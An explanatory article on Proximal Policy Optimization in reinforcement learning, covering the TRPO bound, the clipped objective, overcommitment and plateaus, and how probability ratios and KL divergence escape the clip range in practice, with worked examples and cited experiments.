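# How PPO keeps policy updates small, and how well this works when training conditions change

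## Why a single update can ruin a policy, and what changes during training

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. It trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error, and people have used it to make simulated robots walk, play video games and fine-tune language models. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) described it in *Cliff Diving* as a default method for many practitioners. Simpler methods of the same family take one gradient step on each batch of experience and then discard the batch. PPO takes many steps on the same batch and relies on a few safeguards to keep the network close to the version that collected it. Those safeguards act on one update at a time, so they don't guarantee that performance will hold up over thousands of updates.

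### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step it observes a state (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a set of torques) and receives a reward, a single number such as forward speed minus a penalty for effort. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, written π, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. A neural network computes that distribution, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

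The return is the total reward the agent collects, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.99. Training aims to find a policy π with a high expected return, J(π).

In each iteration of PPO, the current policy acts in the environment and collects a batch of states, actions and rewards. The policy that collected the batch is called the behaviour policy, or the "old policy" in standard PPO. The learner then passes over the batch several times (each pass is an epoch), taking one gradient step per minibatch. The updated policy collects the next batch.

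The update depends on two quantities, the advantage and the probability ratio. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s. It is the expected return from taking a once and then following the policy, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. The advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices. The learner estimates it from data, usually with the help of a second network, the critic, which predicts returns. The probability ratio is the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of it. If the behaviour policy took an action with probability 0.20 and the new policy would take it with probability 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. Every ratio equals 1 before the first gradient step. The update broadly pushes ratios up where the estimated advantage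 is positive and down where it is negative.

### How a bad step feeds on itself

A network that learns to classify photographs can recover fairly easily from a bad gradient step, because the photographs stay the same and the next minibatch corrects the error. A reinforcement learner collects its training data with its current policy, so a bad update can also spoil the next batch. If an update leaves the walking robot falling over after half a second, the next batch consists of half-second falls, with hardly any examples of walking to learn from. The critic, which learned to predict the returns of a robot that walks, now gives poor advantage estimates too. Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, trace severe policy degradation to this dependence on the current policy.

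The size of a parameter change is not a good guide to its effect. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, explains that one bad step can make a policy collapse because seemingly small differences in parameters can produce very large differences in performance.

Sullivan and colleagues tested this directly. They estimated the policy gradient over a million environment steps, moved the parameters of partly trained agents along it, and measured the return at each point. In many environments, the return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. Any peak can look like a sharp drop if the plot covers a long enough distance, so they normalized the gradient's length before comparing tasks. They also found that updates from A2C, a simpler policy gradient method without PPO's clipping, often cause these drops, while PPO avoids them.

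PPO is still vulnerable to unlucky data. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO on four simulated robots, then updated the trained policy separately with many different minibatches and measured the return of each resulting policy. Each update started from the same policy and used the same algorithm, but the returns had a standard deviation of about 799 on the Walker2D task and 234 on Hopper. This suggests that the result of an update depends partly on which minibatch is drawn. However, returns are on different scales in different tasks, and some of the spread may come from randomness in the test episodes, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an update does real damage.

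### What a new policy is worth, in terms of the old one

To choose a safe step, the learner would like to know the return of a new policy before running it. An identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, comes close to providing this:

J(π_new) = J(π_old) + 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d_new(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

Here π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. d_new(s) is the share of time the new policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted by γ. The inner sum averages the old policy's advantages over the new policy's choices in one state, and the outer sum averages the result over the states the new policy visits.

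The proof uses V(s), the old policy's expected return from state s. An action's advantage is, on average, its reward plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. If we sum these advantages, with discounting, along a path that the new policy generates, the V added for each next state cancels against the V subtracted at the following step. This leaves the new policy's discounted rewards minus V of the starting state, which on average equals the new policy's return minus the old policy's return.

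It follows that a new policy whose average advantage is zero or more in every state cannot be worse than the old one. When advantages are estimated, errors make it impossible to be sure that a policy meets this condition. Kakade and Langford cite a standard result for a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the value estimates are off by at most ε, performance can fall by as much as 2γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 198ε, so with an error of just one percent of the possible range of values, the bound exceeds the whole range and guarantees nothing.

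The identity has a more basic problem as a training objective, because the weights d_new depend on which states the new policy visits, and the learner only has data collected with the old policy.

### The surrogate objective

The usual way out is to keep the old policy's state distribution, d_old, and let only the action probabilities change:

L(π_new) = J(π_old) + 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d_old(s) · Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

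This is the surrogate objective, which the learner can estimate from the current batch by multiplying each sampled action's advantage by its probability ratio and averaging the results. At the old policy, L and J have the same value and gradient, so a small enough step that improves L also improves J. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that this gives no guidance on how small the step must be.

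An invented example shows how the surrogate can differ from the true return. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between A and B. Two As earn 0, one A and one B in either order earn 1, and two Bs earn −10. The old policy always picks A, so switching to B at either step has an advantage of 1, calculated with the old policy making the other choice. Suppose the new policy picks B with probability p each time. Ignoring discounting, the surrogate is 2p, while the true return is 2p − 12p². At p = 0.05 these are 0.10 and 0.07, but at p = 0.5 they are 1 and −2. The surrogate is too high because it leaves out the state where the agent has already picked B, which the old policy never reached.

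### The TRPO bound

The error in the example grows with the square of the change, and this holds in general. Schulman and colleagues proved the following bound, the basis of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the algorithm from which PPO descends:

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4γξα² / (1−γ)²

ξ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state under the old policy. α is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions, in the state where that distance is largest. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

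One of the two proofs in the paper explains the square. Suppose both policies choose actions using the same random numbers, matched so that the policies disagree as rarely as possible. In any state, they then choose different actions with probability at most α. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement correctly, because the advantage measures the effect of departing from the old policy for one action and then returning to it. Errors therefore require at least two disagreements, which happen with probability of order α².

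If a learner maximizes the right-hand side of the bound, performance can never fall. The right-hand side equals J(π_old) when the policy does not change, so its maximum is at least J(π_old). The new policy's true return is at least as high as that maximum.

This permits only tiny steps. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600 · ξα², and the same proof implies that the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 200 · ξα. The gain exceeds the penalty only if α is below about 0.005, so the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the old and new policies would choose the same action at least 99.5 percent of the time in every state. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical coefficient makes steps very small, and they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the change. The set of policies within this limit is called the trust region.

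### Why TRPO limits average KL divergence

TRPO limits the KL divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For an old distribution p and a new one q, it is the sum over actions of p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the two are equal and has no upper limit, becoming infinite if q gives zero probability to an action that p sometimes takes. Unlike a true distance, it also depends on the order of the two distributions.

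The square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so a limit on KL divergence also limits total variation. For example, if an old policy splits evenly between two actions and a new one splits 60 to 40, the total variation distance is 0.1. The KL divergence is about 0.0204, so the inequality gives an upper bound of about 0.101 on that distance. Schulman and colleagues used a looser version without the half, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) gives the sharper one.

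The theorem calls for a limit in every state, but so many constraints are impractical to solve and hard to estimate from samples. TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visited, which can be estimated from a batch of data. Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

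Limiting only the average KL divergence weakens the guarantee because the average can hide large changes in a few states. A policy that stays identical in 99 percent of visited states and changes by a KL divergence of 1 in the rest has an average of 0.01, the limit TRPO used in all the experiments. Even when spread evenly across states, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of about 0.07, which is about fourteen times the largest distance for which the theorem's guarantee can hold at γ = 0.99. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) partly closed this gap with a bound that uses the average. The bound limits how much performance one TRPO update can lose, but does not guarantee that performance will not fall.

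TRPO still did well in practice. It learned hopping and walking gaits, while a closely related method with a fixed penalty coefficient made no forward progress on those tasks. But "Trust Region Policy Optimization" also reports that without a final check that shrinks each step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance".

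PPO replaces TRPO's explicit constraint with a clipped loss, which stops rewarding changes in the probability ratio beyond a set range. The TRPO bound remains the usual theoretical starting point, including for recent work on language models such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). Sun and colleagues observe that each further epoch on the same data moves the policy further from the behaviour policy, which weakens the bound's guarantee.

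The bound compares two policies in one fixed environment, so the old return, the new return and the advantages all depend on the same transition probabilities and reward function. If the environment changes after the old policy has collected its batch, the advantages apply to the earlier environment, and the theorem doesn't bound the new policy's return in the changed one, however close the two policies are. Settings where several agents learn at once require a separate bound. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, which no practical algorithm has.

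### Overcommitment: a large step that does not crash

*The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) found that overly large steps have a less dramatic but more important effect than making a walking robot fall over. The main test used a small two-dimensional world with two goals. The near goal gave a reward of 1, the far goal gave a reward of 10, and each time step carried a penalty of 0.01. The experiment ran REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, with 800 randomly chosen step sizes. The step size, or learning rate, scales each parameter change. Each run had up to 2,000 iterations to find a near-optimal policy.

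Runs with step sizes below the best value usually still succeeded, but more slowly. Above that value, the chance of success fell quickly. Returns dropped suddenly in both successful and failed runs, so the drops could not explain the failures. Failed runs instead had low entropy, meaning that the policy had become nearly deterministic. It repeated mediocre actions and stopped trying others, so it collected no data from which it could learn better ones.

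PPO showed the same sharp drop in performance in the small world. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's action distribution also narrowed as the step size rose above the best value. At very large step sizes, the distribution widened again while returns fell, which Jordan and colleagues interpret as probable divergence. Their account does not explain why some neural network policies failed even with small steps.

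They conclude that there is a limit to what any trust region can do. A rule that only requires each update to improve the policy will allow an update that shifts all probability onto an action that is merely better than average, because that shift is an improvement. The agent then stops trying other actions, even if one of them is better.

### Two sources of change and three ways to fail

A learner's training data can change even when its environment doesn't. In this self-induced shift, the policy visits different states as it improves or worsens, and the returns that the critic has to predict change too. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states, in which the agent starts out spending 80 percent of its time in one state and 20 percent in the other. Learning in the common state makes the agent stay there more, leaving it with less data from the other state, where it must learn what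 to do to reach a better policy. Visits to the rare state fall to about one in ten million, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. They computed this for an infinitesimally small learning rate, so the agent gets stuck even though every update would satisfy any limit on update size.

Environment shift occurs when the dynamics, the rewards, the task or the other agents change during training. If the floor under the walking robot turns to ice halfway through training, a gait that earned high returns starts to fail even though no update changed it. A cap on policy change may hurt here, because the robot needs a different gait and has to reach it in small steps. The two kinds of shift often occur together, because a robot that slips also visits new states.

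Three kinds of failure can follow. Policy collapse is a large and lasting fall in performance after earlier success. Many healthy runs also dip, but they recover. A plateau is when performance stops improving below what is achievable, without falling, as in the overcommitment runs and the two-state example. Loss of plasticity is when the network becomes less able to learn new targets after long training on changing data.

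A plateau and a loss of plasticity can look identical on a graph of returns, but they need different remedies. An agent that has stopped exploring may recover if it gets informative data, whereas a network that has lost plasticity will learn slowly even from good data. One can tell them apart by training a fresh network on the same data and seeing whether it learns faster. Jordan and colleagues speculate that a related problem, feature collapse, makes it harder to switch to another policy and so caused the neural network failures that step size could not explain. They did not test this.

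## How the clipped objective works

TRPO's constraint requires second-order calculations and is complicated to program. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted a method that was similarly reliable but used ordinary gradient steps, with many steps on each batch. They found that taking many steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient objective often led to destructively large updates, so they changed the objective.

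### The clipped loss

For one sampled action, let r be the probability ratio and A the estimated advantage. The clipped objective for that sample is

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function returns r if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. The clip range ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization* in OpenAI's Spinning Up course. The learner averages the clipped objective over a minibatch and adjusts the network to increase the average. Deep learning software minimizes by convention, so programs flip the sign, which is why people also call the objective the clipped loss.

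The first product, r · A, is the sample's term in the surrogate objective. The clipped objective takes the smaller of the two products, so it can never exceed the surrogate. Schulman and colleagues therefore call it a pessimistic bound, but it bounds only the surrogate, and the true return can be lower than the clipped objective.

### One iteration in order

1. The current policy acts in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps. The learner stores each state, action and reward, the critic's prediction for the state, and the log-probability that the policy gave to the action.
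2. The learner estimates an advantage for every stored action.
3. It freezes the stored log-probabilities and advantages for the rest of the iteration. The denominator of each ratio stays the same however far the new policy moves.
4. It shuffles the batch and splits it into minibatches.
5. For each minibatch, it computes the ratios and the clipped loss, adds the critic's squared prediction error and sometimes a bonus for randomness in the policy, and takes one gradient step.
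6. It repeats the shuffling and the gradient steps for several epochs, then discards the batch.

The usual way to estimate advantages is generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the critic's one-step errors. If V(s_t) is the critic's prediction at step t, the error is

δ_t = reward_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The critic's one-step prediction error, δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), is positive when a step turned out better than the critic predicted. The advantage estimate is δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, up to the end of the collected segment. At λ = 0 the estimate is just δ_t and depends heavily on the critic being right. At λ = 1 it uses all the rewards in the rest of the segment, which makes it less dependent on the critic but noisier. The experiments in the 2017 PPO paper used λ = 0.95.

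Many programs also rescale the advantages in each minibatch to have mean zero and standard deviation one, as in the PPO pseudocode in *A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022). Subtracting the mean can flip the sign of a small advantage, and the sign determines which of the two clipping limits applies. An action with an advantage near zero can therefore be subject to the upper limit in one epoch and the lower limit in the next, depending on which other samples are in its minibatch.

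In the 2017 experiments on simulated robots, each batch held 2,048 timesteps and each minibatch 64, so one epoch took 32 gradient steps and ten epochs took 320. Each sample appears in only 10 of those 320 minibatches, but its probability also changes during the other 310 steps, mainly because other samples' gradients alter parameters that all states share. The Atari experiments in the same paper used batches of 1,024 timesteps, minibatches of 256 and three epochs, which makes only 12 gradient steps per batch.

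### Clipping has no effect on the first step

Every ratio starts at 1, so at the first gradient step both products equal A and clipping has no effect. The gradient is then A times the gradient of the action's log-probability, which is the ordinary policy gradient.

Huang and colleagues concluded that PPO with one epoch and no minibatches is the same algorithm as A2C if the other settings match. To check this, they trained both on a pole-balancing task for 3,000 steps with the same random seed, optimizer and learning rate. When they added up the parameters in each layer of the two trained networks, the sums agreed to four decimal places.

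Clipping can have no effect until the second gradient step on a batch. With minibatches, that step comes early in the first epoch, when most samples have not yet contributed a gradient but the first update has already shifted their ratios slightly. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) similarly reports that for language models, whose actions are tokens (pieces of text), most ratios on a fresh batch are close to 1 and clipping rarely takes effect.

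If the learner keeps older batches, clipping can affect even the first step, because samples from earlier policies generally have ratios other than 1 at the start. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) study variants that train on data from several recent iterations.

### Four cases

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.50. The limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. The table shows what happens when the new probability is outside this range.

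| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | r · A | Clipped product | Objective | Gradient from this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

When the advantage is positive, the update should make the action more likely. If the ratio is 1.3, it is already above the limit of 1.2, so the objective is flat and the sample contributes no gradient. If the ratio is 0.6, the action has become less likely, and the gradient still raises its probability. When the advantage is negative, the sample contributes no gradient at 0.6, and the gradient lowers the action's probability at 1.3.

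Only one limit therefore applies to each sample, the upper one if the advantage is positive and the lower one if it is negative. A sample contributes a gradient if its ratio r is within ε of 1, or if (r − 1) · A is zero or negative (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*). When a sample contributes no gradient, its ratio can still move further out of range, because other samples' gradients also change its probability.

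When an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction, clipping doesn't apply, and the sample's gradient is r · A times the gradient of the log-probability. The strength of the correction therefore grows with the ratio r. If an action with a positive advantage has become less likely, with a ratio of 0.6, the correction is weaker than it was at the start. If an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, the correction is stronger and has no upper limit. At a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the objective is −5, and that one sample can dominate its minibatch.

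### What the minimum is for

An action with a positive advantage can become less likely because the same network serves every state. Suppose that bending the knee is slightly good for the walking robot in one posture and very bad in a similar one. The gradient from the bad case lowers the probability of bending the knee in both postures.

Without the minimum, the objective would be clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, and the good sample would have no gradient once its ratio fell below 0.8. At a ratio of 0.6, its objective would be 0.8, down from the 1.0 it started with, but the sample would do nothing to raise the ratio again. Taking the minimum restores the gradient in this case.

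In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues tested the version without the minimum on simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, and it failed on every task. They also found that far fewer samples were out of range and had moved in the wrong direction when the objective included the minimum. The minimum is therefore essential to the method, though most explanations of PPO present it only as a way to make the objective pessimistic.

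### Rare and common actions

A fixed range for the ratio limits the change in an action's probability to ε times its old probability. With ε at 0.2, an action at 0.50 may rise to 0.60, while an action at 0.01 may rise only to 0.012. The upper limit has no effect on actions with an old probability above about 0.83, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a new probability above 1.

If every update stopped exactly at the limit, an action with a starting probability of 0.01 would need 22 iterations to pass 0.50. The action would also have to appear in every batch, which is far from certain for such a rare action when batches are small or the state is rarely visited.

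The same changes produce very different KL divergences. Raising the probability of one of two actions from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, as in the earlier example. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.012 gives about 0.0002, roughly a hundred times less. A KL limit of 0.02 would let the rare action's probability rise from 0.01 to about 0.045.

With continuous actions, such as joint torques, the ratio compares probability densities, which can exceed 1, but the limit again allows more change for some actions than for others. Suppose the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width, and the update shifts its mean towards a sampled action with a positive advantage. If the action lies two standard deviations from the old mean, the ratio reaches the limit of 1.2 after a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations. If the action lies one standard deviation away, the ratio reaches the limit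 after a shift of about 0.20. If it lies within 0.6 standard deviations, no shift of the mean can bring the ratio to the limit.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that this can trap PPO on a mediocre action. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three options with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, which it initially picks with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A simplified PPO samples one option at a time. If the reward is positive, it multiplies that option's probability by 1.2 and takes the increase equally from the other two. If the reward is negative, it multiplies the probability by 0.8 and divides the removed probability between the other two.

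The best option's probability rises by 0.04 when the agent samples that option, which happens 20 percent of the time. It falls by 0.06 when the agent samples the second-best option, which happens 60 percent of the time, and rises by 0.02 when the agent samples the worst. On average, it falls from 0.2 to 0.176 in one step. After six steps, it is expected to be about 0.001.

The example overstates the danger, because it uses raw rewards where PPO would use advantages. Once the −50 option became rare enough, the second-best option would be worse than the policy's average, and its advantage would turn negative. Still, when Wang and colleagues ran this problem and a continuous version from random starting points, about 30 percent of the trials got stuck on a poor option. To fix this, they widen the clip range for actions that the old policy rarely chose, using a KL limit to set how much.

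*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* tests a PPO variant that stops a sample's gradient when the KL divergence in that state is too large, whatever the ratio. On full-sized tasks, policies trained this way tended to stay markedly more random than those trained with ratio clipping, which fits the idea that ratio clipping discourages exploration. But the variant also changes how tightly the policy is restricted overall, so ratio clipping's unequal treatment of actions may not fully explain the difference.

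### The 2017 comparison

Clipping became the standard form of PPO largely because it scored best in the original paper, where Schulman and colleagues compared it with no constraint and with two kinds of KL penalty. Both penalties subtract β times the KL divergence from the surrogate objective. The fixed penalty keeps β constant, while the adaptive penalty changes β between updates to keep the KL divergence near a target.

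"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tests each setting on seven simulated tasks: running, hopping, walking, swimming, reaching for a target, and balancing a single and a double pendulum. Each setting has three runs per task, and each run lasts a million steps. A setting's score is the average reward over the last 100 episodes of each run, rescaled for each task so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, then averaged over all 21 runs.

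| Method | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |
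| Fixed KL penalty | β = 10 | 0.69 |

Versions that restricted the policy update scored far better than the one that didn't. The unrestricted version scored below a random policy on average, because it did extremely badly on the running task. All versions took 320 gradient steps per batch, which made the test hard for the unrestricted one.

The evidence for clipping over KL penalties is weaker. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty version, a smaller difference than that between clipping at 0.2 and at 0.3. With three runs per task and no measure of spread, this gap could be partly due to chance. Schulman and colleagues also chose the best setting for each method from the same runs they reported.

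Later results from Wang and colleagues support restricting policy updates, but they don't show that clipping is generally better than the adaptive KL penalty. With ten runs per task, PPO failed on every task when they removed clipping or raised ε to 0.6. Clipping with ε at 0.2 scored higher than the penalty on only three of six tasks, and the two were almost level on one of those, Reacher. Clipping had a large lead only on Humanoid, the task with the most joints to control, where it averaged 6,621 against the penalty's 3,612. The penalty did somewhat better on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

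In the 2017 paper's experiments, PPO outperformed TRPO, A2C and several other algorithms on almost all of the continuous-control tasks. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER, a more complicated method that reuses old data. But ACER had the highest reward at the end of training in 28 games, compared with 19 for PPO. PPO's simplicity was an advantage, and OpenAI describes the clipped version as the main one it used.

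### How epochs, minibatches and the clip range interact

The number of gradient steps per batch is the number of epochs times the number of minibatches. The number of steps and the learning rate determine how far the policy could move on one batch, and ε determines where individual samples stop contributing to the gradient. If the steps are few or small, most ratios never reach their limits, so changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 makes almost no difference.

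As the number of steps grows, more samples reach their limits and drop out of the gradient. Later steps depend on the samples still within range and those that have moved the wrong way. Extra epochs also make the data staler. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this trade-off the K-epoch dilemma, and clipping does not fully remove it.

Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) show in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* that clipping becomes more necessary as the same data is reused for more epochs. They trained policies to build objects such as molecules piece by piece, with the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. With clipping, increasing the number of epochs made learning more data-efficient. Without clipping, training was about as good at 4 epochs, but it was unstable at 8 and failed at 16 and 32. Their version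 of PPO adds a KL term to correct the objective for this kind of problem, so the exact thresholds may not apply to ordinary PPO.

Smaller minibatches add gradient steps without adding epochs, but each step is noisier. Reusing a batch also affects the critic, which trains on the same data but is not limited by the policy's clip range. In a separate test on a grid task, Zykova-Myzina and colleagues found that a critic improved with up to 4 epochs per batch and got worse at 8. Splitting the batch into 2 or 4 minibatches worked about equally well, and splitting it into 8 worked less well.

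No single combination of settings suits every task. Tan and colleagues tuned eleven PPO settings separately for each of 14 tasks, running hundreds of trials per task. The best values ranged from 2 to 16 epochs, from 2 to 64 minibatches and from 0.10 to 0.34 for ε, giving between 20 and 448 gradient steps per batch. The simulated robots all did best with 2 to 4 epochs, while most of the games and puzzles needed 7 or more. Humanoid and Walker2d both used 256 steps per batch, but Humanoid's ε was 0.34 and Walker2d's was 0.12. Walker2d's policy learning rate was also more than five times Humanoid's. Because the search varied all the settings at once, these results don't isolate the effect of any one of them, but they suggest that a value of ε copied from one task may be a poor choice on another.

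## Why clipping does not bound the change in the policy

The clip range sets the point at which a sample stops contributing to the gradient, but probability ratios can still end up well outside that range. One gradient step can move a ratio far past its limit, and the gradients from other samples can then push it further. Even when the ratios in the batch stay in range, clipping does not limit how much the probabilities of actions outside the batch change.

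Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, use a reformulation that makes this easier to see. Maximizing the clipped objective gives the same gradients as minimizing a weighted hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers:

|A| · max(0, ε − sign(A) · (r − 1))

In this form, the sign of the advantage acts as the sample's correct label. The loss is zero once the ratio has moved from 1 by at least ε in the direction of that sign. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the loss is zero at a ratio of 1.2 and also at a ratio of 5. The gradient therefore pushes each sample's ratio towards a change of ε, and the loss does not penalize a larger change in the same direction.

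### One step can overshoot

With ε at 0.2, a sample with a positive advantage keeps its full gradient until its ratio reaches 1.2, and a single step can take the ratio well past that limit. Suppose the old policy gives two actions equal probability. If one gradient step triples the odds of the better action, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and its ratio rises to 1.5. The sample's gradient is then zero, so its own loss does not push the ratio back toward 1.2.

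The first step on a batch, which is never clipped, can also overshoot. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that the size of this step depends on the steepness of the surrogate objective and on the optimizer, not on the clip range. They suspect this is one reason PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate and momentum.

### Other samples and momentum push clipped ratios further

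Because the policy uses the same parameters in every state, a sample's ratio can keep moving well past the clipping limit after its own gradient has stopped. Suppose that bending the knee is a good action for the walking robot in two postures, with old probabilities of 0.50 and 0.80, and that training multiplies the odds of bending by the same factor in both. The ratio in the first posture reaches the limit of 1.2 when that factor is 1.5. The ratio in the second posture doesn't reach 1.2 until the probability is 0.96, which takes a factor of 6. Until then, the second sample's gradient keeps raising the odds in both postures. By the time it stops, the probability in the first posture is about 0.86 and the ratio is about 1.71.

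In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues state the general condition as a theorem. Take a sample whose ratio r has passed its limit, so that its own gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the clipped objective over all samples, and ∇r the gradient of this one sample's ratio. If

(g · ∇r) · A > 0

then any small enough step along g moves the ratio even further from 1. The proof is short, because g · ∇r is the rate at which the ratio changes as the parameters move along g. A clipped sample with a positive advantage is above the range, and a positive rate takes it higher. A clipped sample with a negative advantage is below the range, and a negative rate takes it lower.

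Wang and colleagues checked this condition on a million samples from their benchmark tasks, and it held for 25 to 45 percent of them, depending on the task. Outward pushes are therefore common, but the count does not measure their size. Wang and colleagues attribute these pushes partly to different samples having similar gradients. The gradients can become more similar if the network's internal features degrade during long training.

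Momentum has a similar effect. Adam, the optimizer in most PPO programs, moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients. At its usual setting, the weight of each past gradient shrinks by 10 percent per step. If a steady gradient drops to zero, the average keeps moving the parameters in the same direction, by a total of about nine ordinary steps.

### Actions outside the batch

PPO computes a ratio only for the action that the old policy took. Wang and colleagues prove that keeping this ratio within the clip range puts no limit on the KL divergence in that state. Their theorem covers policies with three or more discrete actions and policies that draw continuous actions from a normal distribution.

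For example, suppose the old policy gives three actions the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the agent takes the first action. If the new probabilities are (0.5, 0.4999, 0.0001), the ratio for the first action is exactly 1. The KL divergence is

0.5 · log(0.5/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.4999) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.0001) ≈ 0 − 0.173 + 1.956 ≈ 1.78

This is 178 times the limit of 0.01 that TRPO set on the average KL divergence, and it grows without bound as the last probability approaches zero. The sample alone would not cause such a change, but gradients from other states can, through the shared parameters. With only two actions, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so keeping the ratio within the range does limit the KL divergence, unless the action is so probable that the upper limit has no effect.

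A continuous policy can also change a lot while the ratio stays near 1, if its distribution narrows. Suppose the old distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 1. A new distribution with mean 0.76 and standard deviation 0.1 has almost the same density at that action, so the ratio is about 1, but the KL divergence, KL(old ‖ new), is about 76.

Sun and colleagues object that an unlimited KL divergence need not matter, because the TRPO bound uses total variation distance, which is only about 0.25 in the three-action example. They prove that if the ratios of all actions in all states lie between M₁ and M₂, the total variation distance is at most the smaller of 1/M₁ − 1 and M₂ − 1. For ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, this bound is 0.2. The true maximum is 0.1, because total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, where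 r is the ratio.

Even if the probability ratio of every action stayed within a clip range of 0.2, including actions the agent never sampled, the total variation distance between the old and new policies could still reach 0.1. That is about twenty times the largest distance at which the TRPO bound can guarantee an improvement when γ is 0.99.

### How far ratios move in practice

Wang and colleagues measured ratios at the end of each iteration, with ε at 0.2. More than 30 percent of the samples were out of range on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d. The largest ratio in the batch exceeded 4 on almost all of their tasks, while the upper limit was 1.2. The largest KL divergence in any visited state also grew during training.

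Sun and colleagues found a similar spread on Ant. A clip range of 0.1 gave the best returns there, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero. The ratios should have stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, but the largest reached about 4.5 and the smallest fell to about 0.007. Their theorem gives a distance below 1 only if the ratios have a lower limit of at least 0.5 or an upper limit of at most 2, so it isn't useful for ratios this extreme. The ratios spread further as the number of epochs increased, with the clip range and learning rate schedule unchanged.

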